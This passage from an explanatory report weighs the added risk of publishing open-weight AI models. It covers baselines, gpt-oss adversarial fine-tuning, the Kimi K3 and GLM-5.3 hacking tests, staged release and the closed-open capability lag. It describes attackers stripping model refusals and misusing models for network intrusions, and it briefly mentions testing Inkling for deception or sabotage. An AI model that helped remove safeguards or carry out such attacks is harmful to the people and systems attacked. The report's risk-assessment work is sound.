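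Outside tests also found a large improvement over K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports results from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. On one cybersecurity test, the score rose from 58 percent for K3 to 95 percent for K3.1 Pro, and on a broader index it rose from 41 to 64 percent. Artificial Analysis published these figures before Moonshot released the weights. The results suggest that the model is good at hacking tasks, but they don't show how much the removal helped because they don't include the build that kept the security material.

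Moonshot's comparison doesn't measure durability either, because it tested the model as released, without fine-tuning to restore the missing skills. The *Deep Ignorance* result doesn't show that Moonshot's removal would last, because O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training and produced models with almost no measurable knowledge of the subject. Moonshot started from K3, without repeating its original training, and ended with a model that still solved four out of five tasks. Even if nobody could undo the removal, it would only lower the success rate from 90.5 to 81.0 percent.

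*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes a statement in which Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a narrower aim than making the model unable to hack. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been available for at least three months. It also argues that open models help defenders inspect their own software, especially older programs that rarely get a security review. These defenders lose some of that help when Moonshot removes security material.

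Whether staying behind the best closed models is cautious enough depends on what attackers could use if the weights weren't public. Outsiders can test the published weights, but they can't repeat Moonshot's comparison without its in-house test and the unfiltered build.

### One version with the knowledge and one without

Rathi and Radford suggest that the developer of a closed model could offer the public a filtered version and give trusted users a fully capable one. They found that the developer could create the second version fairly efficiently by training the first on the missing material instead of starting from scratch, though this would still be quite expensive for an adversary. The developer already has the removed documents, which an adversary would have to collect.

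Another technique trains both versions as a single model. It aims to concentrate what the model learns about a dangerous subject in a part of the network that the developer can later remove. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* explains that this can yield one model with the dangerous capability, for trusted users, and one without it. With filtering alone, the developer would have to teach the filtered model the subject afterward to produce the version for trusted users.

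A developer could combine either method with open release by publishing the weights of the version without the dangerous knowledge and serving the other through an API with identity checks, logs and bans. Detection and response would then cover the more dangerous version, and researchers could still download and modify the public one.

This arrangement suits a subject that few people need and that a developer can separate from the rest, such as how to make a particular virus more dangerous. It would have been less effective for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot could have published the filtered model and reserved the other build for vetted security teams, but the filtered model, which anyone could have downloaded, still solved 81 percent of the exploit tasks.

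## How much risk an open release adds, and compared with what

An open release can put a dangerous ability beyond its developer's control but add little harm if attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be an example, since another open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, did slightly better in Moonshot's own test.

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm it adds to a baseline, which is what would happen without the release. Absolute risk is the total expected harm. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, explain that marginal risk is generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on circumstances for anyone to estimate their absolute probability reliably. But the same release can look harmless or reckless depending on the baseline.

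### The evidence in 2024 and since

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security to measure marginal risk. For one kind of misuse at a time, an analyst takes six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that exist without them.
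4. Look for evidence that open models add to the existing risk, given those defenses.
5. Work out how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Existing defenses can considerably change how much risk an open release adds. A phishing email written by a model still has to get through the same spam filters as one written by a person, so an analyst who looks only at how well the model writes will overestimate the added risk.

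Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk to be low for finding security flaws in software, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use AI too, and there was no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model for this maliciously. The marginal risk was considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made these with Photoshop, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them, but open image models let people without any skill make images of a specific person, even on a phone.

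They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, against the six steps. Six were incomplete, so even if their findings were right, they could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk.

That was the evidence in February 2024, and the judgment about software flaws is now the most outdated. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. Attackers had already used Claude to break into networks, as in the GTG-1002 campaign. In biology, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. The finding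 about sexual images still holds, and offenders now also use open models to make abuse images of children.

Most of this newer evidence shows what models can do or how people misuse closed ones, and much less of it shows how much harm an open release adds. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the risk of open models compared with closed ones was still unclear, and Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

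### Three baselines for the same release

An invented example shows why the choice of baseline matters. Suppose 100 people want to use a new model for equally harmful attacks. If the model did not exist and nothing similar were available, 5 would succeed anyway. If the developer served the model through an API, 15 would succeed, and if it published the weights, 60 would. An older model that anyone can already download would let 50 succeed.

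| Baseline | Successes at the baseline | Successes after open release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such model, and no substitute | 5 | 60 | 55 |
| The same model served by API, and no substitute | 15 | 60 | 45 |
| An older model already downloadable | 50 | 60 | 10 |

Against the first baseline, the 55 additional successes reflect all the help the model gives attackers. The loss of detection and response contributes to that number, but nobody can tell how much from this comparison, because it doesn't include a monitored version of the model. Serving the model through an API would also add risk by this measure, since 15 people would succeed instead of 5.

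The second baseline uses the same model, so the whole difference of 45 comes from losing the developer's controls, only some of which are detection and response. Suppose that refusals and classifiers alone would limit successes to 35, and that bans and repairs lower that number to 15. Then 20 of the 45 additional successes come from losing detection and response, and the other 25 come from losing prevention, including refusals that users can now remove.

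In the third baseline, attackers already have a model that nobody can monitor, so the 10 extra successes come from whatever makes the new model more useful to them, such as greater skill or a lower price.

In practice, a developer choosing between an API and open release often faces the second and third situations together. The API would hold successes to 15 if attackers had nowhere else to go, but a user whom the developer bans can download the older model instead. Let A be the number who succeed through the API, S the number who succeed with the substitute, and R the number who succeed once the weights are public. If everyone who succeeds by a harder route would also succeed by an easier one, the release adds

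R − max(A, S) = 60 − max(15, 50) = 10.

The new model's controls prevented 45 successes when attackers had no alternative, but they prevent only 10 now that attackers have a substitute. Those 10 people need the newer model, so controlling access to it can still stop them.

The calculation assumes that everyone who fails on the API switches to the older downloadable model. In the example, 35 people fail on the API but could succeed with the older model. If only a share m of them switch, the release adds 45 − 35m successes, or 24 if 60 percent switch. Some people will give up because they lack the hardware or don't know which model to choose, so a downloadable substitute doesn't automatically make a new release harmless.

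Organized users do switch, as the chikungunya platform and Zhipu did when Claude's safeguards hindered them. There is no comparable evidence about how often lone novices switch after a ban.

### When small additions accumulate

The argument for judging a release by its marginal risk is that withholding a model prevents only the harm its release would have added. If 50 of the 100 attackers can already succeed with a model they have downloaded, keeping the new one private won't stop them, but it will prevent researchers, businesses and other honest users from running it themselves.

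The objection is that small additions accumulate. Suppose the total starts at 15 successes, and five developers each release a model that adds 9. The total rises to 60. A rule that allowed any release adding fewer than 10 would allow all five, even though together they add as many successes as a single release adding 45. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that risk can build up even when each release looks acceptable.

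The reason is that each release becomes part of the baseline against which the next developer measures its own. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, contrast this moving baseline with a fixed one, such as the technology of 2023, and find that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. Against a fixed baseline, the fifth developer would have to report a total increase of 45, even though its own model contributed only 9.

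Real releases can follow each other in similarly small steps. NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 seven months later, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assessed the model's hacking ability as about equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 the following month.

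Some companies' policies use a baseline that shifts as competitors release new models. By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published frameworks for managing severe risks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths.

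They also point out that releasing a second model as risky as the first leaves the total risk unchanged only if harm doesn't grow with the number of users and attackers can't do more by combining models with different strengths. The first condition fails for accidents such as bad medical advice. The second may fail for misuse if, for example, one model is better at finding software flaws and another at writing exploits.

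A forum post titled *Marginal risk is BS* rejects the approach altogether, using the analogy of a careless laboratory that has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic. The analogy works for accidents. A second such laboratory raises the monthly chance to almost 2 percent, so the first laboratory's carelessness doesn't excuse the second's. But a proper marginal calculation would give the same answer, because the two risks add up. Misuse is different when one model can replace another, because an attacker who already has a good enough model gains little from a second one that is equally good.

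This reply doesn't refute the objection about accumulation, but the objection doesn't show that the fifth developer could prevent all 45 additional successes by holding back, because the first four models would still be in circulation and the total would stay at 51. The example does show that a limit on each release doesn't limit the total. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of its own gpt-oss models. They advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of releases doesn't gradually reach a dangerous level without any one of them standing out.

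### Testing the model an attacker would have

To estimate R, the number who succeed after release, a developer has to test the model in the form attackers will use. Wallace and colleagues note that developers had typically reported how often an open model refused unsafe prompts. That rate describes the released version, which a determined attacker will modify. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals have appeared since its release.

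Testing only the released version of an open-weight model can be misleading, as one of OpenAI's biology tests shows. The test asks open-ended questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20 percent. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so the result didn't measure its knowledge of biology. After OpenAI trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, the copy scored above the experts.

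Wallace and colleagues tested for two kinds of tampering. An attacker might only remove the model's refusals, or might also train it in a dangerous subject. The training is more expensive, but someone could do it by accident while adapting a model for legitimate biology or security work.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the study on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. It assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI then took the attacker's role and trained the model with its own best reinforcement learning methods.

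For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web while answering questions and gave it specialized material, including laboratory procedures in which it had to find errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from capture-the-flag contests.

Because OpenAI could not intervene after releasing gpt-oss, it gave more weight than in earlier releases to what the model would add beyond existing technology. It compared gpt-oss with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model, o3.

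In biology, the altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models, though often only by a small margin. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and on average 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

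The extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking, and o3 matched or beat it on every test. Without hints, none of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of the software for flaws, but so many failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

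Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance what open models could do. OpenAI adds in the model card that even the altered model did not reach "High" capability, the level at which the company's policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

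The researchers based their main conclusion on the third baseline, models that people could already download. They did not give those models the same malicious training as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated how much risk gpt-oss added. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

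The comparison with o3 leaves out most of what makes an API safer, so it doesn't match the second baseline. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most that an attacker could get through jailbreaks or by splitting up requests. This is a sensible upper limit on what o3 could do for an attacker, but it omits the real service's bans and blocked answers. The result shows that gpt-oss was less capable than o3 in most tests, but not that it was less useful to someone OpenAI had banned. The study also doesn't estimate how many attackers OpenAI could have stopped by offering gpt-oss only through an API.

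METR (2025), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 9 of them, including at least part of each of the 6 most urgent. But OpenAI didn't share its thresholds for "High" capability in biology, so METR could not check how far below them the model was.

METR's task did not include judging whether OpenAI should release the weights, or considering attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR's example of a group with more resources is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result.

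Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should specify the attacker before they test, including the attacker's skill, money, organization and time. Otherwise two assessments can appear to disagree when they are about different attackers. OpenAI's imagined attacker could spend millions of dollars, whereas the novices in Clymer and colleagues' calculation had less than $30,000. The same release might help one of these attackers a great deal and the other hardly at all.

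### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that neither model was among the most capable available, so the company mainly asked whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

The company ran its own tests on weapons knowledge, hacking and other misuse. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before release. Among them, FAR.AI tested it for weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for signs that it might deceive or sabotage its users. The company also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. The fine-tuned versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking and performed about as well as existing open models. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add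 material risk.

Besides test scores, Thinking Machines considered whether the models' ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customizing them, would make harmful abilities easier to use. This matters because a model can add risk without being more capable than its rivals. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

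The assessment also has gaps, so its finding of no added risk is weaker evidence than the verdict suggests. The altered versions were trained to comply, which is a less demanding test than OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible. The company's post doesn't give the scores or say how large an increase would count as material. As the AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026, existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

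The largest omission in the verdict on Inkling is a comparison with API access. Thinking Machines could have offered the models only through Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models that stay on the company's servers. The same post says that such a service offers most of the benefits of openness while the provider can still monitor use and revoke access. The verdict includes no estimate of how much misuse this would have prevented. If comparable open models really are as useful to attackers, restricting access might have prevented very little, but that also depends on how many people would switch to them.

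### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reports joint British and American government tests of Kimi K3. It appeared on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot published the model's weights, and covers only hacking.

One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. It scores how far a model gets toward running code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. In the other test, the model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

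| Measure | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws exploited to run the model's own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the US models' average score, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that GLM-5.2 also failed to run its own code. For marginal risk, the gap between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 matters more than the gap between Kimi K3 and the US models, which both headlines emphasize.

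The testers had switched off the American companies' external safeguards to measure the most the models could do. An ordinary customer can't switch those safeguards off, and a banned customer can't use the model at all. Someone Anthropic had banned would have been choosing between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and Kimi K3 was clearly better. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had also completed it in earlier tests, the best of them in seven of ten.

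These results suggest that releasing the weights added some hacking ability beyond that of the models people could already download, but they don't measure how much harm would follow. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that one success under these conditions doesn't show how reliably the model could attack real companies. The testers also ran only a few tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. They did not say whether Moonshot should publish the weights.

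For eleven days before its weights were released, Kimi K3 was available only through Moonshot's service, so API-only access is a real baseline for comparison. The model's safeguards did not prevent hacking in the tests. If Moonshot's service did as little to stop real attackers, releasing the weights removed little protection of that kind. Moonshot could still have banned attackers it noticed on its service, but the tests were not designed to measure whether it would notice them.

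### Two ways to misjudge an API

The Kimi K3 case shows why nobody should assume that an API stops all misuse. Kapoor and colleagues had already warned against treating closed release as inherently safer. In the invented example, an analyst who assumed that the API stopped all misuse would expect only 5 people to succeed with it, the number who need no model. If no substitute were available, the analyst would then conclude that open release adds 55 successes, when it actually adds 45.

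The opposite mistake is to ignore enforcement because every safeguard has been beaten at some point. The analyst then assumes that 60 people would succeed either way, so publishing the weights adds nothing. In this example, that error is much larger than the error from assuming perfect enforcement. If the API were run so badly that 45 people succeeded, publishing the weights would add only 15. Assuming perfect enforcement would then overstate the increase by 40, while ignoring enforcement would understate it by 15.

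If all banned users can switch to the older, downloadable model, 50 people succeed without the release, whether the API alone would have let through 5, 15 or 45. The release adds 10 in each case, so overestimating how many attackers the API stops doesn't change the estimate of added risk. But an analyst who ignores enforcement will still conclude that the release adds nothing, and will overlook the 10 attackers who need the new model.

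How well enforcement works therefore matters most for abilities that downloadable models don't yet have. The best evidence that it works for these abilities comes from classifiers, as in the bird-flu and Zhipu cases. Bans have a poorer record, at least against organized groups. A realistic estimate of how well enforcement works at a well-run service would fall between the two extremes, and would differ between a novice and a state-sponsored team.

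### Counting what defenders gain

People also use open models to prevent attacks, and an estimate of the added risk should account for the harm this prevents. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off an attempted break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026. The winners of a US government competition fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Researchers also needed access to weights to discover how easily people can remove refusals, which is one reason developers now test their models with refusals removed.

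Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh such benefits against the risks. An analyst who adds them should measure both against the same baseline. Suppose the numbers in the example don't account for defenders' use of the models. With the older model, defenders prevent 12 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and with the new one they prevent 16. The release then adds 10 successful attacks but helps defenders prevent 4 more, for a net increase of 6. Crediting the release with all 16 would make it look beneficial, but defenders could have prevented 12 of those attacks with the older model.

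The benefit to defenders can be smaller still when open release is compared with API access, since many defenders could use the new model through the developer's service. Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive use. The weights matter most to defenders who can't send confidential data to another company, who need to modify the model, or whose legitimate requests a closed model refuses.

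Even in hacking, where attackers and defenders use the same skills, it is unclear whether defenders gain more. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that defenders have the advantage of better access to their own systems. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them, and cites an early survey in which experts leaned toward the view that attackers would benefit more, at least in the short term. The balance depends heavily on how quickly people install patches, because the flaws a model finds can help attackers until they are fixed.

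AI helps defenders less against other harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. A model can help design a vaccine as well as a virus, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine. The ability to make sexual images of people without their consent has almost no defensive use.

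## Deciding on a release that cannot be undone

Any estimate of how much an open release will help attackers and defenders may be wrong. If a developer keeps a model behind an API and later finds it harmless, it can still publish the weights, and users will only have had to wait. But once the weights are published, nobody can collect the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as one of the main facts that set open-weight risk management apart.

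Irreversibility also affects when evidence is useful. OpenAI could act on what it learned about GPT-4o's flattery after launch because it still controlled the only copy of the model. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can act only on what it learns before release, and while it gathers that evidence, other people can't use the weights.

### A rule for waiting

A developer can gather evidence in a monitored stage, during which it serves the model through an API, keeps logs and watches what people do. The stage pays for itself if

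(chance it reveals a serious problem) × (chance one exists) × (loss if released) > benefit forgone.

The first chance is conditional on there being a problem to find. The loss is the marginal harm of publishing a model with the problem, so it is smaller if attackers can already download a good substitute.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the model has a serious problem, which would cause a loss of 1,000 units if the developer published the weights. A six-week stage has a 60 percent chance of revealing the problem, but users lose 18 units of benefit while they wait. Waiting avoids an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 30 units, so it is better than publishing immediately. If the stage had only a 30 percent chance of revealing the problem, waiting would avoid an expected loss of 15 units, and publishing immediately would be better. The two options are equally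 good when the chance is 36 percent.

The length of the stage matters too. If each week costs 3 units of benefit, and an undiscovered problem is equally likely to come to light in any week, the example works out like this:

| Length of stage | Chance of revealing the problem | Expected loss avoided | Benefit forgone | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 26% | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 weeks | 60% | 30 | 18 | 12 |
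| 12 weeks | 84% | 42 | 36 | 6 |

The first weeks of testing before release are the most valuable because easily found problems will probably turn up early. After about six weeks, the drawbacks of testing for another week outweigh the likely benefits.

The rule assumes that the developer will hold the weights back if it finds a problem. A company that has promised investors a release date might publish anyway. If it would do so half the time, the expected loss avoided is halved. The rule also ignores harm that people do through the API during the stage, and the extra delay when a false alarm holds back a harmless model.

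Nobody knows the real values, but the rule helps identify which ones people disagree about. Someone who puts the chance of a serious problem at 1 percent instead of 5 would publish at once, since waiting would avoid an expected loss of only 6. Someone who fears a loss of 10,000 would wait even if the stage were unlikely to reveal anything.

### Staged release and the people who wait

Developers can also open a model in stages. Thinking Machines proposes four kinds of limited access before full release. First, trusted defenders use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. This resembles the existing practice of reporting a software flaw privately to the company and giving it time to fix the flaw before announcing it. Vetted defenders then fine-tune the model and build tools that detect or block attacks. Vetted safety researchers examine its internal workings. Finally,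 the public gets monitored access, which lets the developer see how people try to misuse the model.

At each stage, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, so publication is not the automatic last step. A model it holds back today might become safe to publish once defenses improve. The company acknowledges that widening access lets in more potential misusers, and that fine-tuning allows more harmful uses than ordinary API access. It has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or what should stop the process. Without such conditions, a developer could go through all the stages and publish regardless of what it had learned.

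The public stage has a weakness that Thinking Machines doesn't discuss. A misuser who expects the weights to come out soon has little reason to use the monitored service, because in a few weeks they can get the same model without logs or bans. The developer therefore sees less misuse during this stage than publication will bring, and the misusers it doesn't see are likely to be the most patient and careful ones.

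Suppose the stage's 60 percent chance of revealing the problem in the invented example comes from many misusers, each with the same small, independent chance of exposing it. If half of them wait for the weights, the chance falls to about 37 percent, and the stage barely covers its cost. If three quarters wait, it falls to about 20 percent, and the stage avoids an expected loss of only 10.

A stage without incidents can also lead a developer to underestimate the risk. After six weeks without incident, the developer in the original example could lower its estimate of the chance that a serious problem exists from 5 percent to about 2 percent. If three quarters of the misusers were waiting, the right estimate would be about 4 percent.

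A developer can reduce this weakness by not announcing a release date, or by leaving open whether it will publish the weights. It can also rely less on catching real misusers and more on testers who attack a modified copy, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A monitored stage is better at finding faults that nobody has a reason to hide. Ordinary users noticed GPT-4o's flattery, for example, and they wouldn't delay using a new model to avoid being monitored.

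### GLM-5.3

Z.ai tried a short staged release in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company announced on August 14 that it would delay the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected security partners got access in controlled environments. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, told Reuters this was the first time, as far as he knew, that a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights.

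Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the training. On ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, compared with 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and 32.2 percent for Kimi K3. The closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.0 and 76.5 percent. On another test, in which a model has to write working exploits, GLM-5.3 completed 130 of 869 tasks within six hours and GLM-5.2 completed 39. These are Z.ai's own measurements.

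Sources differ on who could use the model during the delay. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, say that security partners tested it first and API access came later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article the education company DeepLearning.AI wrote before the weights came out, lists subscriptions from $18 a month and API prices. Both accounts may be right, since eWeek describes a tiered rollout that reserved the sensitive exploit features for vetted partners.

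Two weeks was probably long enough for partners to test the model and for some software projects to fix flaws. Z.ai listed 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects and offered to scan other projects' code. But two weeks was a short time to observe misuse. Anthropic needed ten days just to work out the extent of the September 2025 espionage campaign after noticing it. Anyone planning an attack with GLM-5.3 also knew roughly when the weights would arrive. Z.ai's model card doesn't include results from the partners' tests, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay revealed anything.

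The waiting rule leaves out one benefit of a delay like this, which is that defenders may use the stage to prepare even if it reveals no new problem. In the version of the example where waiting saved 15 but gave up 18, an expected loss of 35 remained after the stage. If defenders' repairs cut that loss by a tenth, they would save another 3.5. Waiting would then save 18.5, slightly more than it gave up.

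DeepLearning.AI's article also reports that Z.ai had by then published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model in the same family. The article doesn't give hacking scores for Flash, so it is unclear how much Flash's release undercut the delay.

Once the main weights were public, they spread quickly. In early September, Hugging Face listed 410,074 downloads in the preceding month and 37 compressed versions made by other people. Z.ai had added safeguards against malicious requests, but acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the published model.

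OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on August 17 that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". DeepLearning.AI's article suggests that the alarm may be greater than the threat warrants, because Kimi K3 had done poorly on ExploitBench in the government tests. But GLM-5.3 did much better than Kimi K3 on the same benchmark, so Kimi K3's result offers limited reassurance about GLM-5.3.

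GLM-5.3 also shows that a developer can't be sure what abilities it is releasing when it publishes weights. The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June, and all of its improvement came from further training. Anyone with enough money and skill could in principle have trained the public GLM-5.2 weights into a much better hacking model, whether or not Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3. A developer that tests only a model's current abilities will miss what better training methods may later get out of the same weights.

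### Green, yellow and red

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published the framework by Tse and colleagues, which uses GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. It sorts models into three zones by the risk that remains after safeguards:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards or retrains the model for harm | Publishes the weights with documentation and keeps collecting feedback |
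| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures by the developer and the hosting platforms | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted people, or offers an API while it evaluates whether to publish |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release |

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. A company that serves its own model can handle a yellow-zone risk with controls on its servers. An open release gives up those controls, so the developer has to bring the risk down to green before publishing the model, or keep it behind some form of controlled access. If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the developer can no longer suspend it, and hosts, platforms and the people defending against attacks have to respond.

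For the same reason, the framework counts an ability as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one. Suppose society can tolerate 15 successful attacks, and a model might enable 30 if nobody supervised its use but only 10 through a well-run API. The developer could offer this model through the API, but it could release the weights only of a model that would enable at most 15 attacks without supervision.

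Tse and colleagues base the threshold on four considerations. The first is where people will run the model, which the developer of an open model can't control. The second is who might misuse it, which after release could be anyone from amateurs to teams able to strip its safeguards. The third is what the model can do, which for open weights means the most a skilled attacker could get it to do after retraining it. The last is how well society can withstand the harm, so better defenses could raise the threshold over time.

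The framework gives no formula for weighing these considerations and doesn't specify how much lower the threshold should be. Two careful developers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer that wants to publish has a reason to choose green. Outside review would help, and the framework recommends the most intensive testing and audits by third parties for models that surpass the best closed ones. Models well below that level need only lighter checks.

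It also advises developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the training data, the later training or the tools a model can use. GLM-5.3's large gains from later training alone support that advice. But once the weights are public, strangers can make the same kinds of changes without testing anything.

### How a lag gives defenders time

How long society has to prepare depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. AISI used two kinds of test to measure this gap for hacking in the July 2026 study that also tested DeepSeek V4-Pro.

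The first kind consisted of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking an encryption scheme. Eighteen suited a technically minded person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with several years' experience, and 8 an expert. Each model got five attempts per task. In the second kind, the model had to attack a simulated network from beginning to end. These tests included the 32-step attack that the British and American institutes later gave Kimi K3. Each model had ten runs.

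AISI then measured the lag between the release of an open model and the earlier release of a closed model that had performed about as well. GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, came out in June 2026. On the separate tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of 4 months. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under 7 months. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

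The figure of 4 to 7 months applies to the best open model. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by 5 months on the separate tasks, but in the 32-step attack it did worse than a closed model released 7 months earlier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them and because a model may get stuck when it lacks either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

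In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both newer than the closed models that GLM-5.2 had matched, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. The study can't show how long open models will take to repeat those jumps, which is another reason not to project the figure forward. UK AISI / CAISI found Kimi K3 well below the best closed models in July, and by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 came closer to them in August.

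A lag between closed and open models helps defenders because they can see a new capability before it is openly available. When a closed model can find a new kind of flaw, software companies with access to it can look for those flaws in their own products, write patches and get customers to install them. If most customers install the patches before an open model matches the closed one, people who download the open model will have fewer flaws to exploit. Criminals may misuse the closed model in the meantime, but its developer can at least look for them.

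Defenders can spend only part of the lag finding and repairing flaws. Suppose they need 30 days to get access to the closed model, 45 to find and repair the flaws, and another 30 to install the repairs on enough computers, for a total of 105 days. A six-month lag would then leave about 75 days to spare and a four-month lag about 15, so shortening the lag by a third would remove four fifths of the safety margin.

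A developer can lengthen the lag by holding its weights back, as Z.ai did for two weeks. The extra time helps only if no other developer publishes a comparable model first and defenders can use the time to prepare. Many organizations run old equipment that will never receive a fix. In biology, preparing may mean developing and distributing vaccines, which takes far longer than four months.

### The case for publishing

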